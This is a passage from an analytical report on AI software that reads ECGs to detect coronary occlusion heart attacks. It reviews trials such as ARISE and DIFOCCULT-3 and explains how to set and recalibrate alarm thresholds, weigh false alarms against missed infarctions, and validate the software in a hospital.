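The curve that Hedström and colleagues fitted to human infarcts gives a rough idea of how much heart muscle patients could lose during these waits. Suppose a patient has an ECG two hours after the pain begins and the artery stays completely closed until angiography.

| Time from ECG to angiography | Time since the pain began | Threatened muscle that is dead |
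|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 3.5 hours | 34% |
| 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 50% |
| 19 hours | 21 hours | 95% |

On these assumptions, cutting the delay to treatment from 2.8 hours to 90 minutes saves about a sixth of the threatened muscle. For a patient who would otherwise wait 19 hours, treatment at 90 minutes saves more than half. The real losses are probably smaller for many patients, because some arteries open and close repeatedly and some patients have collateral vessels. The curve is least reliable at long delays.

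One small study appears to contradict the idea that delay enlarges the infarct. Of the 53 patients with a blocked left anterior descending artery in *Failure of standard contemporary ST-elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiogram criteria*, 20 never met the STEMI criteria. These 20 waited significantly longer for treatment than the other 33, yet their infarcts were about the same size.

Suppose both groups arrived two hours after the pain began, and doctors reopened the artery one hour after arrival in one group and two hours in the other. The curve predicts that 27% of the threatened muscle would be dead in the first group and 40% in the second. The researchers judged infarct size by peak troponin and ejection fraction (the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat). These indirect measures vary so much between patients that a study of 53 people could easily miss such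 a difference. The patients without diagnostic ST elevation may also have had better collateral circulation, which slowed the death of their muscle enough to offset the longer wait.

Supporters of the occlusion approach conclude instead from the similar infarct sizes that these occlusions are as serious as STEMIs and deserve equally fast treatment. That is a reasonable inference about severity, but the study doesn't show that faster treatment would have made the infarcts smaller.

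Randomised trials of earlier angiography in NSTEMI are a stronger objection. Kite, Kurmani and colleagues (2022), in *Timing of invasive strategy in non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*, combined 17 trials with 10,209 patients. The relative risk of death with early angiography was 0.90 (interval 0.78 to 1.04), so the trials did not establish that it saves lives. Early angiography did reduce recurrent ischaemia and shorten the hospital stay.

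But most of the patients in such trials have no occlusion, which can hide a benefit for those who do. Suppose a quarter have an occlusion, and their risk of death is 1.67 times that of the others. They would then account for 36% of deaths. If early angiography prevented a fifth of the deaths among them and none among the others, total deaths would fall by only 7%, a relative risk of 0.93. The combined result is compatible with both this benefit and none. These trials also generally exclude patients who need an angiogram immediately, and "early" can mean many hours after the artery closed, when most of the muscle may already be dead.

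### Faster treatment in Taiwan and South Korea

The randomised ARISE trial in Taiwan found that AI interpretation of ECGs sped up treatment for STEMI. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) reports that the trial assigned 21,989 emergency patients who had an ECG to AI interpretation and 22,005 to usual care, 43,994 in total. The median time from the ECG to arrival at the catheter laboratory was 43.3 minutes with the software and 52.3 without it. Healio (2023) reports that the gain was larger during regular hours than at night and weekends.

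The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports a median time from arrival to the reopening of the artery of 82 minutes with the software and 96 without it. These times come from only 77 patients in the software group and 68 in the control group, because few people who have an ECG in an emergency department have a STEMI. The review adds that the trial took place at a single centre and that the analysis was not by intention to treat, which means keeping all patients in the group to which they were randomised. Not doing so may have favoured the software.

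The two groups did not differ in ejection fraction, peak troponin or length of stay, but cardiac deaths were less frequent in the software group (odds ratio 0.73, p = 0.029). The review suggests that more consistent treatment times contributed to this, which seems unlikely. These figures imply about 80 cardiac deaths with the software and 115 without it. Treating 77 patients with STEMI about 15 minutes sooner could hardly prevent 35 deaths, especially when their infarcts were no smaller. The difference may be due to chance, or the software may have helped patients with other conditions.

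ARISE is good evidence that an alert can save some minutes. However, the alerts were for STEMI, which doctors usually recognise anyway, so the trial provides little evidence about occlusions without ST elevation, where patients wait much longer.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar reduction in delay in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, their study at a hospital in Busan, South Korea. For a year, the hospital showed doctors the output of a program called ECG Buddy on alternate days. The mean time from arrival to the reopening of the artery was 40.0 minutes on days with the software and 47.3 minutes on the other days. The gap was wider for patients with atypical symptoms, such as dizziness or pain in the upper abdomen (42.3 minutes against 57.1). In-hospital mortality among admitted patients was about 17% in both groups.

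Choi and colleagues did not randomise the days, and their study of 1,524 patients was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. The reference standard for STEMI was a panel's reading of the ECG, so the software's reported sensitivity of 96.7% applies to STEMIs that the panel could see on the tracing.

### What DIFOCCULT-3 has found so far

The DIFOCCULT-3 trial in Turkey studies occlusions without ST elevation. It assigns interventional cardiologists, the doctors who reopen arteries, to one of two approaches, and each patient receives the approach of the team on duty. One group follows the usual division into STEMI and NSTEMI. The other looks for an occlusion in every patient, using clinical judgement, Queen of Hearts and a bedside heart ultrasound, and performs an immediate angiogram if anything suggests a total or near-total blockage.

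Recruitment began in October 2024. The trial's main outcome is death or readmission within a year. Its second primary endpoint, according to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah, is the same outcome in patients who have an occlusion but do not meet the STEMI criteria. The researchers also measure infarct size, from blood markers within 72 hours and by ultrasound within a week.

According to early results in a press release from PMcardio (2025), the brand under which Powerful Medical sells the software, reperfusion was up to five hours faster with the occlusion approach and short-term outcomes were better. The release gave no figures for the outcomes, and "up to" five hours could describe a small group of patients.

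*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, March 2026) presented a more detailed analysis. The trial had enrolled 6,007 patients, of whom 4,089 had no diagnostic ST elevation. For such patients, guidelines already recommend an urgent angiogram if an NSTEMI has certain high-risk features, such as shock or pain that persists despite treatment. The analysis compared this safety net with the occlusion approach.

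| Patients without diagnostic ST elevation | High-risk NSTEMI criteria | Occlusion approach |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,894 | 2,195 |
| Patients with an occlusion | 1,287 | 1,274 |
| Occlusions identified | 7.1% | 63.7% (811) |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 79.9% |

The safety net caught very few occlusions, at least as doctors applied it in these hospitals. The occlusion approach found nine times the share of occlusions, but it still missed 463 of 1,274, even with software, ultrasound and cardiologists who were looking for blocked arteries. The number of false alarms is less certain because the abstract's figures conflict. A specificity of 79.9% implies about 185 false alarms, but the abstract also reports that 1,115 patients were reclassified as needing urgent treatment, which would mean 304.

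More than half of these patients had an occlusion, well above the 25% to 34% in the meta-analyses of NSTEMI. This is partly because the trial's definition of occlusion also includes arteries with reduced flow if the narrowing is severe or contains a clot. The approach would probably have a lower PPV in an ordinary emergency department, where occlusions are much rarer.

The analysis has no data on deaths or readmissions. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* gives 2026 as the expected date for the one-year results. In June 2026, Tomala and Kłaczyński concluded that no trial had yet shown that AI-guided care for heart attacks reduces deaths, further infarctions or repeat procedures.

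Even a clear benefit in DIFOCCULT-3 would not prove that the software caused it, because cardiologists in the same group also use ultrasound and have instructions to treat suspected occlusions at once. The trial is also open-label, meaning doctors know which approach they are following. This knowledge can affect whether a patient dies only through treatment, but it might also affect whether a doctor readmits someone. If the approach does not improve outcomes, one possible reason is that doctors still found too many occlusions too late.

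### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary emergency angiogram. The doctor passes a catheter through an artery in the wrist or groin, which can cause bleeding and, rarely, a stroke. The injected dye can damage the kidneys, particularly if already weak. Patients usually receive anti-clotting drugs beforehand, which can be dangerous if the chest pain comes from a tear in the aorta instead of a blocked coronary artery. Concentrating on the heart may also delay the correct diagnosis.

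An activation also burdens the hospital. At night it brings several staff in from home, and during the day it can delay another patient's procedure. A team that is often called in unnecessarily may respond less readily to the next alarm.

Some false alarms do more harm than others. In Sweden, 133 of the 237 patients whom Queen of Hearts wrongly flagged had an infarction without an occlusion. Many of them would have needed an angiogram within a day or so, so the alarm would mainly have led to an earlier procedure, perhaps at night. The other 104 had no infarction and had the most to lose from an unnecessary procedure. The five departments averaged two or three false alarms each per month over the 20 months. Of the 480 patients flagged, 349 had an angiogram during their care anyway, so sending every flagged patient to the catheter laboratory would have added at most 131 angiograms.

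Software can also reduce needless activations. In ARISE, angiography did not confirm 6.5% of suspected STEMIs in the software group, compared with 15.8% in the control group, according to Healio. In Busan, however, the software was less specific for STEMI than the physicians (75.9% compared with 84.5%), so it would wrongly flag 241 of every 1,000 patients without a STEMI, while the physicians would wrongly flag 155.

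The largest reported reduction in needless activations comes from the three-hospital US registry described earlier, where the software could have prevented 349 of 431. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* cautions that this gain is modelled, because the researchers applied the software retrospectively. If doctors had activated the catheter laboratory only when the software flagged the first ECG, 48 of the 601 patients with a real STEMI would have had to wait for a later ECG or another sign.

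## Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering the cut-off of an infarction alarm finds more patients with a blocked artery but also raises more false alarms. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which ECG data can't determine. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) lists the choice of operating threshold among the obstacles to wider use of AI in ECG reading. Developers often set the threshold with a statistical formula that doesn't account for the harm each kind of error causes.

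### When an alarm is worth raising

Suppose a patient has a probability p of an occlusion. Let B be the net benefit of an alarm if the artery is blocked, and H the net harm of an alarm if it is not, each compared with no alarm. On average, the alarm gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. It is worth raising when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, t. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the two don't have to be valued separately. Setting t only requires deciding how many false alarms one caught occlusion is worth, which is B / H, or (1 − t) / t.

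| Threshold probability | False alarms that one caught occlusion is worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

The table can also be read in reverse, from a threshold to the relative harms it implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

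Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so some would accept 19 unnecessary advanced operations per cancer and others only 1.5. A hospital that asks its own cardiologists and emergency doctors about occlusion alarms should expect their answers to vary widely too.

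B includes only what the alarm adds. If a doctor would have recognised the occlusion anyway, the alarm saves a few minutes at most, but if the patient would have waited until the next day, it could save a lot of heart muscle. The evidence on harm is too limited to estimate B precisely, so using a range of thresholds is safer than using a single one.

### Cost ratios that nobody chose

With calibrated scores, the default cut-off of 0.5 sets B equal to H, which few doctors would accept.

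The Youden index is another common way to choose a cut-off. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and developers pick the cut-off that makes it largest. Lowering the cut-off a little raises the index as long as the share of infarctions gained is larger than the share of other patients wrongly flagged. At the best cut-off the two shares are equal, so a tracing with that score is equally common in both groups and leaves the odds of infarction where they were before the ECG. The threshold probability is therefore the prevalence, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, and the implied cost ratio is

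B / H = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

In *Multimodal deep learning for acute myocardial infarction detection from 12-lead electrocardiogram*, Gupta, Hilgendorf and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 145,656 ECGs from three Swedish hospitals to predict a discharge code for acute infarction. The patients had come to an emergency department with symptoms such as chest pain or breathlessness. At the cut-off chosen by the Youden index, 0.439, sensitivity was 0.736 and specificity was 0.793.

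About 7% of the ECGs came from patients with an infarction. For every 1,000 ECGs, the network would therefore find about 52 of 70 infarctions, miss 18 and raise 193 false alarms. That averages fewer than four false alarms per infarction found, but at the cut-off set by the Youden index, finding one more infarction would add about 13 false alarms.

The ratio also varies between hospitals. Prevalence was 5.9% at the largest hospital and 9.6% at another, so maximizing the index makes one missed infarction equivalent to 16 false alarms at the first and 9 at the second. Nothing about the patients or their treatment justifies the difference. When Gupta and colleagues held out each hospital in turn for testing, the Youden cut-offs ranged from 0.338 to 0.500.

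The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, leads to a different cut-off. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (patients flagged + patients with the condition)

Flagging one more patient, whose probability of infarction is s, adds 2s on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if s is more than half the current F1. For calibrated scores, the best cut-off is therefore half the highest F1 the software can reach, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

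The number of false alarms that a detected infarction is worth then depends on how good the software is. If its best F1 is 0.8 for anterior infarction, the cut-off is 0.4 and a detected infarction is worth 1.5 false alarms. If its best F1 is 0.2 for lateral infarction, the cut-off is 0.1 and a detected infarction is worth nine. This sixfold difference arises because the software is worse at finding lateral infarctions, not because they are more important. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 performance measures for two qualities. The first is that the correct probabilities give the best expected result. The second is that the measure either is purely statistical or accounts properly for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that had neither quality.

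Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for patients with and without the condition in proportion to their numbers. Gupta and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 0.837, much higher than the ordinary F1 of 0.325, but at a prevalence of 7%, a test that never flagged anyone would have a weighted F1 of about 0.90.

Herman and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.1106 for Queen of Hearts by maximising the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses the counts of true and false positives and negatives to measure how closely the flags match the diagnoses. This formula also has no term for the relative harm of missed infarctions and false alarms.

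### The Swedish cut-off table

Lindow and colleagues' *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* gives the counts for Queen of Hearts at 19 cut-offs, so the trade-off at each can be calculated. The table shows six of them. The percentages here come from the counts because some of those printed in the paper don't match them. At a cut-off of 0.95, for example, the printed PPV is 57.5%, but the counts give 72%. The last column compares each row with the one above.

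| Cut-off | Occlusions found (of 467) | Sensitivity | False alarms | PPV | Extra false alarms per extra occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 158 | 34% | 60 | 72% | – |
| 0.90 | 189 | 40% | 86 | 69% | 0.8 |
| 0.50 (default) | 243 | 52% | 237 | 51% | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 268 | 57% | 428 | 39% | 7.6 |
| 0.10 | 284 | 61% | 585 | 33% | 9.8 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 64% | 818 | 27% | 14.6 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.05 finds 57 more occlusions and raises 581 more false alarms, or about 10 for each extra occlusion. Of the 638 additional patients flagged, 9% have an occlusion, which is the break-even probability. A hospital does better with 0.05 if its threshold probability is below 9%, and with 0.50 if it is above. With only 57 extra cases, the true break-even point could be anywhere from about 7% to 11%.

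Net benefit puts the occlusions and the false alarms on one scale. With n as the number of patients,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor converts false alarms into an equivalent number of detected occlusions. At a threshold probability of 10%, for example, nine false alarms offset one detected occlusion. The net benefit of the default cut-off is then (243 − 237/9) / 24,511, or 8.8 occlusions per 1,000 patients, compared with zero for never raising an alarm and 19.1 for a perfect detector.

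| One catch is worth | Threshold probability | Net benefit per 1,000 at 0.50 | Net benefit per 1,000 at 0.05 | Best of the 19 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 0.2 | −21.1 | 0.90 |
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 7.5 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 8.8 | 8.5 | 0.15 |
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 9.4 | 10.5 | 0.05 |

If the scores were calibrated for these patients, the best cut-off would equal the threshold probability in every row. Instead, the best cut-off for a threshold probability of 20% is 0.50. Consistent with this, 22 of the 110 patients (20%) who scored between 0.40 and 0.60 had an occlusion. In these emergency departments, the default of 0.5 therefore works as if detecting an occlusion were worth four false alarms, not one. That ratio may be sensible, but it was not chosen deliberately. According to Lindow and colleagues, the default was set to optimise sensitivity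 and specificity in patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome.

Different statistical formulas give very different thresholds on the same data. F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.85, but it stays between 0.51 and 0.52 as the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.90, while the number of occlusions found falls from 249 to 189. The Youden index is highest at 0.05 and might be higher still at lower thresholds. Because only 1.9% of the patients had an occlusion, the index gives one detected occlusion the same weight as 51 false alarms.

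Even at 0.05, the software misses 167 occlusions. They are among 23,393 patients with scores of 0.05 or less, about one in 140 of whom has a blocked artery. Flagging the whole group would mean 139 false alarms for each extra occlusion found. A somewhat lower cut-off would find a few of the 167 with fewer false alarms for each, but no reasonable threshold for opening the catheter laboratory would find most of them. Detecting the rest requires other information, such as a repeat ECG, leads on the back or a troponin test.

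### One score, two actions

H depends on what happens after the alarm. A needless emergency angiogram carries the risks described earlier, but a needless second look at an ECG only interrupts a doctor and takes a few seconds. A score can therefore be high enough to justify a second look but far too low to justify opening the catheter laboratory.

B changes with the action too, because a second look helps only if the reader recognises the occlusion. If r is the chance of that, and h is the harm of an unnecessary look, the threshold becomes

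t = h / (h + r × B)

Suppose catching an occlusion does as much good as nine needless openings of the laboratory do harm, and a needless opening is as bad as 50 needless looks. If the harm of a needless opening is set at 1, B is 9 and h is 0.02. If readers recognise 40% of the occlusions they are shown, the alarm threshold t is 0.02 / (0.02 + 3.6), or about 0.6%. The threshold for opening the laboratory is 10%.

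On these assumptions, a doctor should look at the ECG of every patient with chest pain, as is usually recommended, since 1.9% of the Swedish patients had an occlusion. The software's alarm is then more useful for prompting a step between this first look and an angiogram, such as a careful reading by a cardiologist, a repeat ECG after a few minutes or a bedside ultrasound.

The Swedish counts suggest how two cut-offs could divide the work.

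| Score | Patients | Occlusions | Share with an occlusion | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.50 | 480 | 243 | 51% | Call the catheter laboratory team or the cardiologist on duty |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.50 | 638 | 57 | 9% | Expert reading, repeat ECG, leads V7–V9 |
| 0.05 or less | 23,393 | 167 | 0.7% | Usual care, including troponin |

The middle group would be six or seven patients per department per month. It is unknown how many of the 57 occlusions an expert would recognise, because Lindow and colleagues did not have the tracings re-read. A repeat ECG might help more, because it can show changes that were not there the first time.

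The upper cut-off is debatable. About half the patients above 0.50 had no occlusion, whereas Herman and colleagues put the share of needless activations for suspected STEMI at 15–25%. Even at a cut-off of 0.95, 28% of alarms were false, so a hospital that wanted to stay within that range would have to go higher still and would find at most a third of the occlusions. However, more than half of the false alarms at 0.50 were infarctions without an occlusion, for which an early angiogram does less harm.

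### The same score in a different population

Herman and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 93.7% among patients, 21.6% of whom had an occlusion. If both figures held at the Swedish prevalence of 1.9%, the results for 1,000 patients would be as follows.

| Prevalence | Occlusions | Found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 216 | 174 | 49 | 78% |
| 1.9% | 19 | 15 | 62 | 20% |

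The number of false alarms barely changes, but there are far fewer occlusions. A hospital that bought the software because of its PPV of 78% might find that four in five alarms were false.

Scores need a similar correction. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated score depends on the starting odds in the original population. To move it to a new population, the hospital replaces those odds with its own:

new odds = old odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

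A fall in prevalence from 21.6% to 1.9% multiplies the odds of infarction by 0.07. A score of 0.50, which means odds of 1, then corresponds to a probability of 6.6%. To act at a true probability of 10%, the hospital would have to set the cut-off on the original scores at 0.61.

The formula is only approximate, because it assumes that patients with occlusions have the same kinds of ECG in both places, and that patients without occlusions do too. The Swedish emergency departments see fewer obvious STEMIs and more unremarkable tracings. At a cut-off of 0.05, Queen of Hearts had a sensitivity of 64% there, a specificity of 97% and a PPV of 27%. The correction is a reasonable starting point, but a hospital should replace it with its own results once it has enough of them.

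*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AiTiA MI, Korean software that estimates the probability of any acute infarction, on the first ECGs of 12,630 emergency patients in Europe. One group came from several centres (APACE) and the other from Basel alone (APACE-Light). Infarctions were nearly as common in these groups (19% and 18%) as in the Korean patients used to develop the software (22.8%), yet scores above 20% overestimated the probability of infarction.

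The calibration slopes were 0.66 and 0.75, where 1 is ideal, so the scores were too extreme. Correcting for prevalence can't fix this, because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. The developers would have to refit the relation between score and probability on local patients.

Champetier and colleagues also looked for a cut-off at which 70% of flagged patients would have a STEMI or an occlusion. A score of 79% achieved this in the Basel group. The same cut-off gave a PPV of only 58.5% in the other group, although specificity was almost identical (97.6% against 97.9%), probably because STEMI was half as common there (3% of patients against 6%). A PPV target therefore has to be rechecked in each population, even when the software separates patients equally well.

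### Separate thresholds for site labels

A single threshold would suit anterior, inferior and lateral infarction if their scores were all calibrated and missing any of them did equal harm. Otherwise, separate thresholds make sense. Weighted training, for instance, can distort the scores of a rare label more than those of a common one. The harm from a missed alarm can also differ. An anterior infarction usually threatens more heart muscle, but a doctor is more likely to notice it without help, so the alarm may add more for a lateral or posterior infarction.

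For an emergency alarm, the site of an acute infarction often matters less than whether there is one. Suppose a tracing has a 4% chance each of anterior, inferior and lateral infarction, and only one of them can be present. The chance of some infarction is 12%, which is above a 10% threshold, but software that checks each label separately will raise no alarm. If infarctions can occur at several sites together, the chance of any infarction is lower than the sum, so a separate output for any acute infarction is better than adding the label probabilities. The site labels can then help the doctor decide where to look.

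The shortage of cases described earlier makes it hard to set a separate cut-off for each infarction site. If developers choose the strictest cut-off that still finds 16 of 20 lateral infarctions, their estimate of its sensitivity will be imprecise and slightly too high. Its expected sensitivity in new patients is 76%, not 80%, because they fitted it to those 20 cases. With 327 inferior infarctions, the same procedure would give a sensitivity between about 76% and 84%.

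Choosing the cut-off by F1 can make matters worse. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a score contains no information about a label, flagging everyone maximises expected F1. For lateral infarction in PTB-XL, which has a prevalence of 0.94%, this would give an F1 of about 0.02, compared with zero for flagging no one. They found this behaviour in a system that assigned 26,853 subject headings to medical articles. When the system lost the useful features for rare headings, the cut-offs that maximised average F1 made it assign those headings often. An ECG program tuned in the same way could print "lateral infarction" on a large share of normal tracings.

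Two posterior infarctions are too few to tune a threshold. Developers can combine posterior with lateral cases, or start from the threshold of a more common label and correct it for prevalence, but they will not know the sensitivity for posterior infarction until someone collects more cases.

### A rule-out test with 99.6% sensitivity

Some software is designed to rule out infarction, which requires a very low cut-off. The best-known study of such software is *Artificial intelligence applied to electrocardiogram to rule out acute myocardial infarction* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025; not the team that reviewed 88 studies). It tested the first version of AiTiA MI on 8,493 patients, 1,586 of whom had an acute infarction, in 18 Korean emergency departments. The doctors did not see the scores.

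The developers had set two cut-offs in advance on a scale from 0 to 100. A score below 3.0 meant low risk, and a score of 48.5 or more meant high risk. The lower cut-off had a sensitivity of 99% in earlier data, and the upper one had a specificity of 90%.

| Risk group | Patients | Infarctions | Share with an infarction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 697 (8.2%) | 6 | 0.9% |
| Intermediate | 5,932 (69.8%) | 454 | 7.7% |
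| High | 1,864 (22.0%) | 1,126 | 60.4% |

Only six infarctions fell into the low-risk group, so the sensitivity was 99.6%. But the software ruled out infarction in only 691 of the 6,907 patients who didn't have one, a specificity of 10%. The other 90% would still have needed the same tests.

Labelling 697 randomly chosen patients low-risk would have missed about 130 infarctions, for a sensitivity of 92%. The software missed six, so its low scores are informative, but most of its reported sensitivity comes from ruling out so few people. In a commentary for clinicians, the cardiologist Michael Crawford calls the result remarkable and expects the software to identify patients who could go home, but he doesn't give the specificity or the share of patients ruled out.

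Lee and colleagues justify the low cut-off with a survey in which clinicians accepted missing an infarction in 1% of cases or fewer. Van Calster and colleagues, however, argue that a fixed minimum sensitivity has no basis in decision theory, because the harm it implies for a missed case, relative to a false alarm, depends on specificity and prevalence. In the Korean study, the software spared 691 patients further tests for every six infarctions missed. Using it to rule out infarction is therefore worthwhile if a missed infarction is less than 115 times as bad as testing one healthy patient unnecessarily.

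The ratio was much worse in Europe. Champetier and colleagues tested the second version with its preset rule-out cut-off of 2%.

| Study | Ruled out | Sensitivity | Specificity | Infarctions missed | Patients correctly spared per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, first version | 8% | 99.6% | 10% | 6 | 115 |
| APACE, second version | 14% | 97.6% | 17% | 23 | 30 |
| APACE-Light, second version | 19% | 97.5% | 23% | 34 | 41 |

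A fall in sensitivity of two percentage points means that about six times as many infarctions are missed. In Europe, between 2% and 3% of the patients ruled out had an infarction. None of the lower cut-offs tested brought both sensitivity and NPV above 99%. More than half of the missed infarctions were type 2, in which the heart needs more oxygen than its blood supply delivers, usually without a new clot. Type 2 made up about 5% of infarctions in Korea and almost 20% in Europe.

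The software did better at excluding occlusions. At the 2% cut-off, it missed one occlusion in APACE and three in APACE-Light, a sensitivity above 99% in both. But at that cut-off, about 80% to 85% of the patients without an occlusion still needed further tests. A single ECG can therefore give near-perfect sensitivity, but only at a cut-off too low to use as an alarm.

Adding troponin makes the rule-out more useful. In the Korean study, 0.5% of low-risk patients with a normal first troponin had an infarction, compared with 8.6% of those with a raised one. A low ECG score should therefore not override a raised troponin. Employees of the manufacturer, Medical AI, co-wrote both studies, although the European one concludes that the software works better with troponin than alone.

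The best test can also depend on the threshold probability. In Korea, the software and the HEART score, a checklist that includes troponin, had almost the same AUROC (0.878 and 0.877), but the software had the higher net benefit mainly at threshold probabilities below 8.6% or above 38.5%. Between those thresholds, the checklist may be the better choice, which the AUROC doesn't show.

### Alarm fatigue

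The main practical objection to a low cut-off is alarm fatigue. People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, even to true ones. The simple cost rule leaves this out because it treats each alarm as a separate decision and assumes that someone acts on it.

A lower cut-off could lose its advantage if doctors respond to slightly fewer of its alarms. Suppose a hospital considers catching one heart attack worth 19 false alarms. In the Swedish table, the net benefit is then 10.5 per 1,000 patients at a cut-off of 0.05, against 9.4 at 0.50. If doctors acted on every alarm at 0.50 but on only 85% of alarms at 0.05, true and false alike, the net benefit at 0.05 would fall to 8.9. The lower cut-off remains better only if doctors act on at least 90% of its alarms.

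It is uncertain whether doctors would respond less. The Swedish, Korean and European researchers ran their software without showing the results to the treating doctors, so none of these studies measured fatigue. In the Swedish study, each of the five departments would have had about five alarms a month at a cut-off of 0.50 and eleven at 0.05. That seems too few to cause fatigue, but the count includes only the first ECG from each patient's first visit for chest pain. A hospital that ran the software on every ECG would have more alarms.

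The objection is much stronger for other threshold settings. At its Youden cut-off, Gupta and colleagues' network would flag about one ECG in four, and about four in five of those flags would be false. At the Korean rule-out cut-off, 92% of patients would be flagged, so a flag would give clinicians almost no information.

A randomised trial of STEMI alerts gives some indirect support for keeping urgent alarms accurate. Chen and colleagues cite the trial as evidence of faster treatment, and 89.5% of its alerts were correct. But STEMI is easier to detect than an occlusion without ST elevation, so the trial can't show that a less accurate alarm would have failed.

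Alarm fatigue is therefore a stronger reason to avoid interrupting staff for every moderate score than to ignore those scores. Only the 480 Swedish patients who scored above 0.50 would need an alarm that interrupts someone's work. For the 638 in the middle group, the software could add the tracing to a list for a cardiologist to read within minutes, or prompt a nurse to repeat the ECG. If the list grew too long to read in time, the hospital would have to raise the lower cut-off, whatever value the cost rule gave.

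## Testing, output wording and monitoring in a hospital

Even at a cut-off of 0.05, Queen of Hearts missed 167 of the 467 occlusions in the Swedish emergency departments. A hospital using such software therefore needs a plan for the patients the software doesn't flag, and first has to find out how many of them have an occlusion.

### Testing on consecutive patients

Published sensitivities are a poor guide for any one hospital because they depend so much on which patients the researchers included. Before anyone relies on the software, the hospital can test it on stored ECGs, or on new ones with the output hidden from the treating doctors.

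The test should include all consecutive patients who arrive with symptoms of a possible heart attack, whether or not a doctor suspected one. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted, ECG-Based Triage of Patients With Chest Pain*, for example, covers an unselected group in a chest pain unit. ECGs that the software can't read should count as unflagged. The Swedish researchers excluded 2,032 patients without a usable ECG. If 1.9% of them also had an occlusion, counting them would add about 39 missed cases and lower the sensitivity from 52% to 48%.

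A hospital cannot give every patient an angiogram, so it needs another way to find occlusions among patients the software did not flag. *Balancing Innovation and Reality*, a review on the emergency medicine blog REBEL EM, describes weaknesses in how a Korean team developed and tested a STEMI detector. The team developed it using only patients who had undergone a procedure to open an artery, which left out any infarction that doctors had failed to recognise. The team then tested it on 2,699 emergency patients with chest pain, a much better group, but some of them had no angiogram, so the researchers relied on CT or heart ultrasound instead. The reported sensitivity of 95.4% may therefore be too high.

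A better method is to start from the troponin results. In the Swedish study, 1,589 patients had an infarction, and the software flagged 376 of them. By the study's definitions, the other 1,213 included all 224 missed occlusions. A reviewer could find these occlusions by reading those 1,213 files, about 12 per department per month, without opening the files of the other 22,800 unflagged patients.

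This method still misses patients who went home before their troponin rose. The hospital should also search for deaths and new admissions within 30 days, including those at other hospitals. Reviewers shouldn't see the software's score. They should identify the site of the infarction from the angiogram or an ultrasound, because a missed infarction may have no recognisable site on the ECG.

### How many patients the test needs

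The number of occlusions needed to estimate a sensitivity S to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 138. At a prevalence of 1.9%, the hospital would need about 7,300 patients. The last column assumes a department of average size in the Swedish study, with about 245 eligible patients a month.

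| What the hospital wants to measure, to within 5 points | Occlusions | Patients | Time for one department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity near 90% | 138 | 7,300 | 2.5 years |
| Sensitivity near 70% | 323 | 17,000 | 6 years |
| Sensitivity near 52%, as in Sweden | 384 | 20,200 | 7 years |
| Sensitivity near 90% for a wall with a fifth of all occlusions | 692, of which 138 affect that wall | 36,400 | 12 years |

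The first row is optimistic, since measuring a sensitivity near 50% takes nearly three times as many patients. Using stored ECGs avoids most of the waiting, and hospitals can pool their results if they use the same definition of an occlusion. One month's patients are enough to estimate a specificity of 97% to within about two percentage points, so a hospital will know its false-alarm rate long before it knows how many occlusions it misses.

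A smaller test can still disprove a sales claim. Thirty occlusions take about six months to collect. If the software finds 12 of them, its true sensitivity is between about 23% and 59%, which rules out an advertised 90%. If it finds 27, the interval is 73% to 98%, which is consistent with the claim, but the hospital still doesn't know whether the software will miss one occlusion in four or one in fifty.

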